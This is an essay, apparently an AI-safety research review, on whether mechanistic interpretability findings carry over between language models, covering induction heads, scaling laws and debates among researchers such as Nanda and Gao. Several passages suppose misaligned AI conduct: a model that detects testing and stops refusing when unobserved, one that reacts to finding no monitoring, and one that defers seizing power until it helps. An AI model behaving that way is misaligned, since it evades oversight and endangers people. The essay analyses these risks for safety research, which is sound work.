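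The tests might have missed real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the tests can detect when a network uses two mechanisms.

In the same study, model scale accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance across functional measures, such as how accurate each circuit was, and word frequency accounted for 3.4 per cent. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of measurements from their mean. Readers could easily mistake this result for evidence that mechanisms change greatly with scale.

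Bayat Makou and colleagues think the main cause is how well each model does the task to begin with, though with only five models they cannot separate size from other differences. The smallest model was right between 30 and 67 per cent of the time, depending on the words, while the others were always above 92 per cent. The circuits in the five models averaged 42, 92, 96, 93 and 88 per cent accuracy on the words used to extract them. Leaving out the smallest model removes about 98 per cent of the variance in those figures, so nearly all the apparent effect of scale on this measure comes from one model being bad at copying.

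### Mechanisms that appear suddenly

The copying task depends on induction heads, which are among the most widely shared mechanisms known. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later has "Ada" again. One head, called a previous-token head, has already marked the position of "Lovelace" as coming just after "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the position with that mark and makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. In all four of the larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, heads with this attention pattern were concentrated in the part of the circuit that every frequency band shared.

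Induction heads form abruptly during training. Tigges and colleagues cite work by Olsson and colleagues showing that they appear after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. In most of the Pythia models, they emerged soon after 2 billion. An analysis of one of these models at 1 billion tokens would not have found the mechanism it would soon use for copying.

Induction heads form suddenly, but their timing is regular enough that a researcher who had watched one Pythia model form them could have predicted roughly when the next one would. That prediction depends on another model having already gone through the change.

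Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla on exam questions with four options, where guessing gets about 25 per cent right. They compared the answers the models chose by letter with those they chose when scored on the text of the answers.

| Weights | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-weight model had some of the knowledge but apparently could not connect an answer to its letter. On an artificial version of the task that required no knowledge, only the largest model beat chance. Even a complete study of the two smaller models would not have found a working multiple-choice mechanism, because neither had one.

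Better measurements of the small models would not have solved this. Researchers extrapolate by measuring something at several model sizes and extending the trend. If a mechanism's strength is zero at every size they measure, they cannot tell from those measurements whether it will appear at 10 billion weights, at 70 billion or never, or which algorithm it will be. They would have the same problem with a dangerous ability that first appeared in a new model.

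However, the ability may depend more on training data than on size. Lieberum and colleagues think it appeared so late because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because they are hard for a network. Mueller and colleagues later found good support for a similar algorithm in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which fits this explanation. Researchers might therefore be able to produce some mechanisms early by training a small model on the right data, but they would have to suspect the mechanism first.

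### Two ways to add

Even when two networks learn the same task from the same examples, they may learn different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues showed this in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, for the addition task that Nanda and colleagues had explained with rotating dials. That algorithm is the clock. In the pizza algorithm, the network instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial:

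$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha+\cos\beta\\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta\end{pmatrix} = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, so the network can recover the answer from it. But its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. On the dial with $k=14$, each unit is 44.60 degrees, so 50 and 54 are 178.4 degrees apart, almost opposite each other, and their midpoint is only 1.4 per cent of the way from the centre to the rim. This dial therefore contributes almost nothing to computing 50 + 54, and a network that uses the pizza algorithm has to rely on its other dials. The clock algorithm works equally well for every pair.

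Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and networks forced to attend equally to both numbers tended to learn the pizza. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes in settings could switch the algorithm, and that some networks ran several in parallel. Both algorithms can answer every question correctly, so test scores would not reveal the switch. Someone who wrongly assumed that a new network used the clock would mispredict which sums it was most likely to get wrong if something disturbed it. Even with the same settings, Li and colleagues' bracket models followed different rules when their random starting points or the order of the examples differed.

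### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they use animals to predict what a chemical will do to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To infer from rats that a chemical causes cancer in humans, a toxicologist has to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both. But finding that out seems to require studying the mechanism in humans, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

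Steel answers that the toxicologist needs to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two species are likely to differ in a way that affects the outcome. Background knowledge of biology helps to identify those stages. If all the earlier differences can affect the outcome only through the same later stage, comparing that stage may cover them too.

One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The livers of both animals convert it into a form that damages DNA, but mice are much better at neutralising this form. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists should closely examine how human livers neutralise it. They can do some of this with liver tissue, without exposing anyone to aflatoxin.

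Interpretability researchers can often make such comparisons more easily than toxicologists. Once a developer has trained a new model, researchers can read all its activations and test each stage on harmless inputs. The inference isn't circular, because they need to know something about the new model's mechanism but don't need to have seen the model in an emergency. For the choice between Mary and John, past comparisons suggest checking how the new model detects a repeated name, and whether the heads that suppress repeated words help or hurt. For exam questions, it is worth checking how the model matches answers to labels, because this step partly failed to generalise even within Chinchilla.

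Steel's shortcut of comparing a late stage is harder to use with transformers. Lieberum and colleagues note that every component of a transformer has, in principle, a direct connection to the output. A difference in an early layer can therefore affect the output without passing through the later stage being compared. To rule this out, researchers would have to put a bound on the effect of everything outside the mechanism in the new model and show that it is small.

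### Which models to expect to be alike

Steel's method also depends on knowing where two systems are likely to differ. Biologists can draw on evolutionary theory and long experience comparing species. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability has no comparable theory and proposes a way to start building one.

Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and a theory would predict from these which models share a mechanism. Trott also mentions a hypothesis that larger models trained on more data come to represent things similarly, in which case their mechanisms might converge too. Mechanisms in two models can correspond in what they do, where they are, when they form in training, how they connect to other components, and what shape they take in weights or activations. Probably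 only a match in what they do is necessary for calling them the same, but other matches strengthen the claim. Induction heads match well in the first four of these respects.

Trott tested two of these respects, timing and position, on heads that attend to the preceding token. The test covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random starts each. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the preceding token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position was much less consistent. They appeared in layer 3 in some of the smallest models and layer 4 in others, although these models were identical in design.

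Trott also correlated the models' curves of attention over training. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, and it was higher when both were large. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Trott measured only what the heads attended to, not what they contributed to the output, and every model came from one family with the same training data. Trott describes this setup as close to the easiest case, and chose it because a theory that failed here would be unlikely to hold elsewhere.

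Trott's explanation for why some mechanisms recur can help developers decide which stages to compare. Attending to the previous token, or to an earlier repetition, helps a model predict almost any text, so training pushes nearly every language model towards it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a new model trained on similar text will have such a stage. If the training data contains few situations in which a model discovers that nobody is monitoring it, training does much less to shape how the model responds to that discovery. Models could easily differ in the stages that produce this response, for the same reason that the bracket models differed, and developers most need to compare those stages.

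Comparing stages also checks only the mechanism that researchers already know about. Suppose an old model refuses dangerous instructions by recognising the danger and then raising the refusal logit, and researchers confirm that a new model does both. The new model may also have learned to recognise when it is being tested, and to lower the refusal logit when it finds no sign of a test. The prediction that it will refuse could then be wrong even though both of the old stages are intact.

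## Whether compact laws of trained networks exist

Researchers who compare mechanisms anew in each model are building a catalogue. One entry might describe how GPT-2 small discards a repeated name, and another how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. A law would also cover cases nobody has studied, and it would have to be compact enough for people to state, test and calculate with.

### Relations that survive interference

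The philosopher James Woodward separates causal relations from mere regularities by asking what happens when somebody interferes. A relation between two quantities is invariant if it still holds after someone changes one of them. It needs to hold only for some range of changes, not all of them.

Suppose a shopkeeper's spring scale stretches by 1 centimetre for every 2 newtons of force. Someone who has measured it at 2, 4 and 6 newtons can predict that 10 newtons will stretch it by 5 centimetres, whether the force comes from apples or a hand. At 100 newtons the spring bends out of shape and the relation fails. The stretch may also correlate with the time shown on the shop's clock, if customers buy heavier goods in the afternoon, but moving the clock's hands won't stretch the spring.

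A validated law needs this sort of invariance, within measured limits. Researchers can change a neural network's input, its activations, or its training, which produces a different network. The clock algorithm for addition still works when the two numbers change, but changing the network's attention can replace it with the pizza algorithm. The clock algorithm is therefore a law of only some networks that add.

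### Laws of the training process

The most developed case for general laws concerns training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue from five kinds of evidence that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging. They want it to become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

| Evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
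|---|---|---|
| Some simplified networks have exact solutions | Networks without non-linear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Networks become simpler to describe as they approach infinite size | Layers with infinitely many units | The gas law, derived for infinitely many molecules |
| Short formulas fit some overall measurements | Loss falls steadily as models grow | Boyle's law |
| Theory can separate the effects of training settings | Doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step hardly alters the course of training | The number that predicts whether flow in a pipe is turbulent |
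| Similar patterns recur in different networks | Models come to represent data in similar ways | Different materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

Some of these laws are exact. Take a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, which multiplies its input $x$ by each in turn and outputs $abx$. If training moves in very small steps, each weight changes in proportion to the other:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -g\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -g\,a$$

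where $g$ depends on the current error. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2 - b^2\right) = -2gab + 2gab = 0$$

so the difference between the squares never changes. Suppose the weights start at 4 and 1, and the network has to learn to multiply by 56. The difference between the squares is 15 at the start and must be 15 at the end, so the weights finish at 8 and 7. Many other pairs also multiply to 56, including 14 and 4, but training from this starting point can't reach them. The law predicts the finished weights without anyone running the training.

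Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in more realistic networks, where ordinary training preserves them only approximately. They also point to mathematical studies of the algorithms networks learn for modular arithmetic, the kind of task Nanda and colleagues analysed. Such studies could eventually explain why training produces a particular mechanism.

Another law relates the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step, to the sharpness $s$, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. In a simple valley where the loss is $\tfrac12 s w^2$, one step of training changes the weight $w$ to

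$$w - \eta s w = (1-\eta s)\,w$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $s = 15$, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but settles. With $s = 25$, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and the overshoot grows. The weight settles only when $s$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

Although a real network's loss is far more complicated than this valley, when researchers train a typical network on all its examples at every step, the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. When they varied the learning rate in three network designs, the sharpness levelled off at or just above the predicted value each time. The relation therefore passes Woodward's test for a range of interventions, and theorists can explain much of it. But the relation describes the shape of the loss, and two networks with the same sharpness could behave in opposite ways in an emergency.

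### Forecasting the loss

The best-known law of deep learning predicts a model's average error before anyone trains it. A language model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. For models of similar design, the average loss falls as a power of the number of weights $N$:

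$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Researchers fit the constants $N_c$ and $\alpha$ to models they have already trained. This formula applies when neither data nor computing power limits the model, and similar formulas relate loss to data and to computing power. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues reported an $\alpha$ of about 0.076 in 2020. At that value, a model with ten times as many weights has $10^{-0.076}$, or about 84 per cent, of the loss.

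Suppose a developer measures a loss of 4.00 with 10 million weights and 3.36 with 100 million. The formula predicts 2.82 for a billion weights and 2.37 for 10 billion. AI laboratories use such forecasts to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong, according to *Position*, a paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) that calls for a science of how training produces behaviour.

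This is a real extrapolation to new models, but nobody can yet derive the exponent for realistic networks from their data and design. Simon and colleagues list several rival explanations, based on structure in the data or on details of the network or its training. Without an accepted explanation, developers can't be sure how far the trend extends. The trend must eventually flatten, because the loss approaches zero under the formula and no model can predict every next word of human writing.

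The formula also does not predict what a model will do in a particular situation. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to all but one of a million test tokens, and at that token a character in a story refuses a dangerous order. The first model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01. Their losses on that token differ by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, but their average losses differ by only 0.0000046, which is too small to show up in a forecast accurate to four decimal places.

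Skills can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Biderman and colleagues cite research that found such jumps only after separating the loss by type of example. A law can therefore predict the average loss accurately without predicting when individual abilities appear or disappear, such as the letter-matching ability that appeared between the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Chinchilla.

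### From average error to behaviour

Simon and colleagues' theory mainly describes aggregate statistics, and they favour accurate average-case predictions over strict worst-case limits. They consider it almost hopeless to build a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems. They also warn that most aggregate measurements don't appear to follow any simple law, and they expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases.

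These are sensible limits for a physics of learning, but safety often depends on the worst case. Learning mechanics could help more by predicting which mechanisms a given training process will produce, which would supply part of the theory that Trott wants.

Biderman and colleagues aim for an account of the training process, which would apply to every model the process creates. They think most mechanistic interpretability is still descriptive, because it explains what a finished model computes but not why training produced that computation. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, correct training that is heading towards a bad result, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

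Some of this already works for memorisation, where a model stores passages of its training data and can repeat them. In work that Biderman and colleagues cite, partly trained versions of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model would memorise. Developers could use such a forecast to remove sensitive text before the model has memorised it. They would still have to begin training the model and have a measurable property to forecast. Developers can check for memorised text by comparing a model's output with its training data, but they have no equally direct check for how a model would behave if it could act without supervision.

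Biderman and colleagues say that researchers could predict a property without knowing what drives it, by fitting a curve to past runs. The power law for loss comes close to this kind of prediction, as did the weapons codes whose parameters designers adjusted to match old tests.

### Why there may be no short account

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that compressing a model into a simple explanation discards the unusual cases that safety depends on. It quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules existed for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago.

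The strength of this argument varies with the task. Addition has a short rule, so the network that adds with rotating dials has a compact explanation, but there is no short rule for recognising pedestrians. Refusing a dangerous request may combine both kinds of task. There is probably no short rule for recognising danger in an unfamiliar request, but the later step, in which a signal for danger raises the logit for refusing, could be simple. Researchers might then find a compact law that begins with "if the model represents this request as dangerous", though they would still need some other way to predict when the model does so.

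Park (2022) raises a broader doubt in *The limited upside of interpretability*. Park thinks the repeated interaction between an AI agent and its surroundings will plausibly be computationally irreducible, which means no simplified model can reach the outcome without going through the intermediate steps.

In arithmetic, a formula can sometimes replace a long calculation. For example, $100 \times 101/2$ gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050, without 99 additions. Another calculation starts with any whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28. Nobody knows a formula for the number of steps, so the practical way to find it is to carry out the calculation.

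Park's main analogy is with ecology. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be long before it gets there, but ecologists struggle to predict what an invasive species will do, because nobody can list in advance every feature of the surroundings that will matter, and the species may create conditions that have never existed before. Park expects both problems to arise with advanced AI agents. He concludes that the most efficient way to predict an agent's behaviour is to run it in its exact environment, even when data from inside the agent are available.

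He accepts that broad models can make robust predictions, but expects them to be limited in scope. The gas law works because it averages over an enormous number of separate collisions. In an ecosystem, a few local interactions can decide the result, so less averages out. An AI agent may be similar if one decision, such as whether to disable its monitoring, changes everything that follows.

Park offers the $1.6 billion Human Brain Project as a warning. In his account, it failed because it tried to simulate the brain by building up from neurons. In a comment on the essay, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, replied that bad management and inflated goals could explain the failure equally well. Beren also listed advantages that interpretability researchers have over brain researchers, including knowing a network's equations exactly and being able to repeat an experiment on identical copies.

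Irreducibility matters less here than Park suggests, because developers do not need to predict an event faster than it happens. A nuclear explosion lasts a fraction of a second and takes a supercomputer much longer to simulate, but the simulation is still valuable because it destroys nothing. Developers could likewise accept a very slow analysis of an AI agent if the analysis were safe and correct.

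Park's preferred method also requires the exact environment, which developers don't have for a future emergency, so they can't use the method where they most need it. Under his argument, they can then make only broad predictions, which may or may not include the ones they need.

### Winning at chess and not seizing power

Another reader, Erik, answered Park with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, because it searches ahead and gives a high value to positions in which it is clearly winning. If researchers found the same arrangement inside a single large neural network, they could guess that it played well before it had played a game, and so use fine detail about the network to make a broad prediction about its behaviour.

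An analyst can safely predict that AlphaZero will win, even if they are wrong about most of its moves, because so many different games end that way. If the opponent does something unexpected, AlphaZero searches again and finds another route to a win.

The prediction "It will never give up its queen" is much harder to justify, because AlphaZero plays to win and giving up the queen sometimes wins the game. The analyst would have to know either that no position will arise in which giving up the queen wins, or that the program prioritizes keeping its queen over winning.

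The prediction that an AI system will not seize power could resemble either the prediction of a chess win or the prediction that AlphaZero will keep its queen. If the system consistently prefers to stay under human control, and looks for another plan whenever its current one would weaken that control, its developers could predict the outcome without knowing its individual actions, much as they can with a chess win. But if its only goal is to finish its tasks, and it has never been in a position where taking control would help, it may hold back only until such a position comes up, just as AlphaZero keeps its queen only until giving it up would help it win. Both systems could pass every test that developers had tried.

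To distinguish them, researchers would have to find the preference inside the network, show that it governs the choice of actions, and show that it still does so in unfamiliar situations. Patching and ablation can help with the first two. The third is easier for chess, because the rules define a win in every position, even new ones. No such rule defines seizing power. An agent that copies itself to a second server to finish a backup may or may not be seizing power, and the network may internally classify that case differently than its developers would.

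The two predictions also differ in how much error is acceptable. A chess program that loses one game in 100 still usually wins, but a single seizure of power could be irreversible. The chess example therefore supports the claim that irreducible systems can have predictable outcomes, but researchers can count "will not seize power" among them only if they can establish what keeps producing that outcome.

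Richard, a third reader, objected that calling something irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Chemists can often accurately predict what happens outside the conditions they have tested, while ecologists often can't. He saw reasons to expect interpretability to resemble either field, because networks are very complicated, as ecosystems are, but experiments on them are very easy to reproduce, as in chemistry.

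### What researchers now expect

Early hopes for interpretability did not depend on compact laws. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account of one of the field's founders, reports that he believed researchers could turn a neural network into code that people can understand. He accepted that the code might be tens of millions of lines long, like the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. It would describe one model completely. Olah also expected networks to become easier to interpret up to about human ability, and then harder as their concepts became unfamiliar to people.

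In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a more practical goal: the equivalent of a medical scan, with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and ways around a model's safeguards. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

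As evidence, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This supports the idea of a diagnostic scan, although a planted flaw gives searchers something definite to find. He also estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, while researchers had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model.

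A scan could improve safety without providing a law, just as doctors can find a tumour without a theory that predicts who will develop one. But researchers would have to repeat the scan for every new model, and finding "most" problems is a modest standard when a missed problem might be the one that matters in the critical regime.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once thought interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

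Nanda sees proving a negative as the main difficulty. Finding a circuit for deception would tell researchers something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of a model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough. He suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception would belong to the clean structure, but he isn't sure. He doesn't think tests of outward behaviour are reliable enough either, so he recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

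Nanda and Amodei disagree less than it seems, since both expect the tools to improve and to catch real problems. Amodei expects the tools to become a reliable check, but Nanda expects the remaining errors to stay too large for that, at least without a breakthrough. He thinks one is possible, because AI systems might eventually do the research themselves.

In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on "proxy tasks" that are possible with today's models. One of his examples is predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers who made such predictions repeatedly and noted their failures would start to build the sort of record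 that JASON wanted for weapons designers.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helped to change its direction. It had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on new kinds of input than an ordinary one, but according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this turned out to be largely false. That result counts against the assumption that an explanation people can read will also generalise better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given in the same month, Nanda (2025) added that the technique was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

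His main example of success is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which he treats as a partial repair of a broken safety test. The steering was certainly useful, but success in one model does not establish a relation that holds in the next.

Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has to compete on useful tasks with methods that never look inside a model, so only the work that beats those methods may survive. One reader of Nanda's announcement asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their research by its expected applications. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Finding compact laws, if they exist, may take years of work on questions with no immediate use, but a search for laws that don't exist would look the same.

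Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the search that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks advanced AI will probably look very different from present models, so he wants knowledge that carries over to it. He argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes will break it.

Gao's evidence comes from models that his team trains with few connections so that their circuits are easier to find. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The new models' circuits also pass a slightly harder test, in which the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average over all kinds of training text rather than over the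 one task.

The comparison favours the new circuits because Gao's team designed the networks to have simple circuits. Gao thinks the techniques could extend to existing models, and he hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as a step towards larger models. But he writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

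In the discussion of Gao's essay, one reader argued that humans can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. The reader wondered whether an ambitious programme that settled for good approximations would still differ from the pragmatic one. Backup heads make even an approximate answer hard to trust.

A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the possible inputs but no single explanation for all of them. Sun's study of addition, in which Gemma used different circuits for different kinds of sum, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Local laws could still be very useful, as Hooke's law is for a spring that isn't overstretched. But to use one in an emergency, developers would have to know which region the emergency fell in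 and whether anyone had explained that region.
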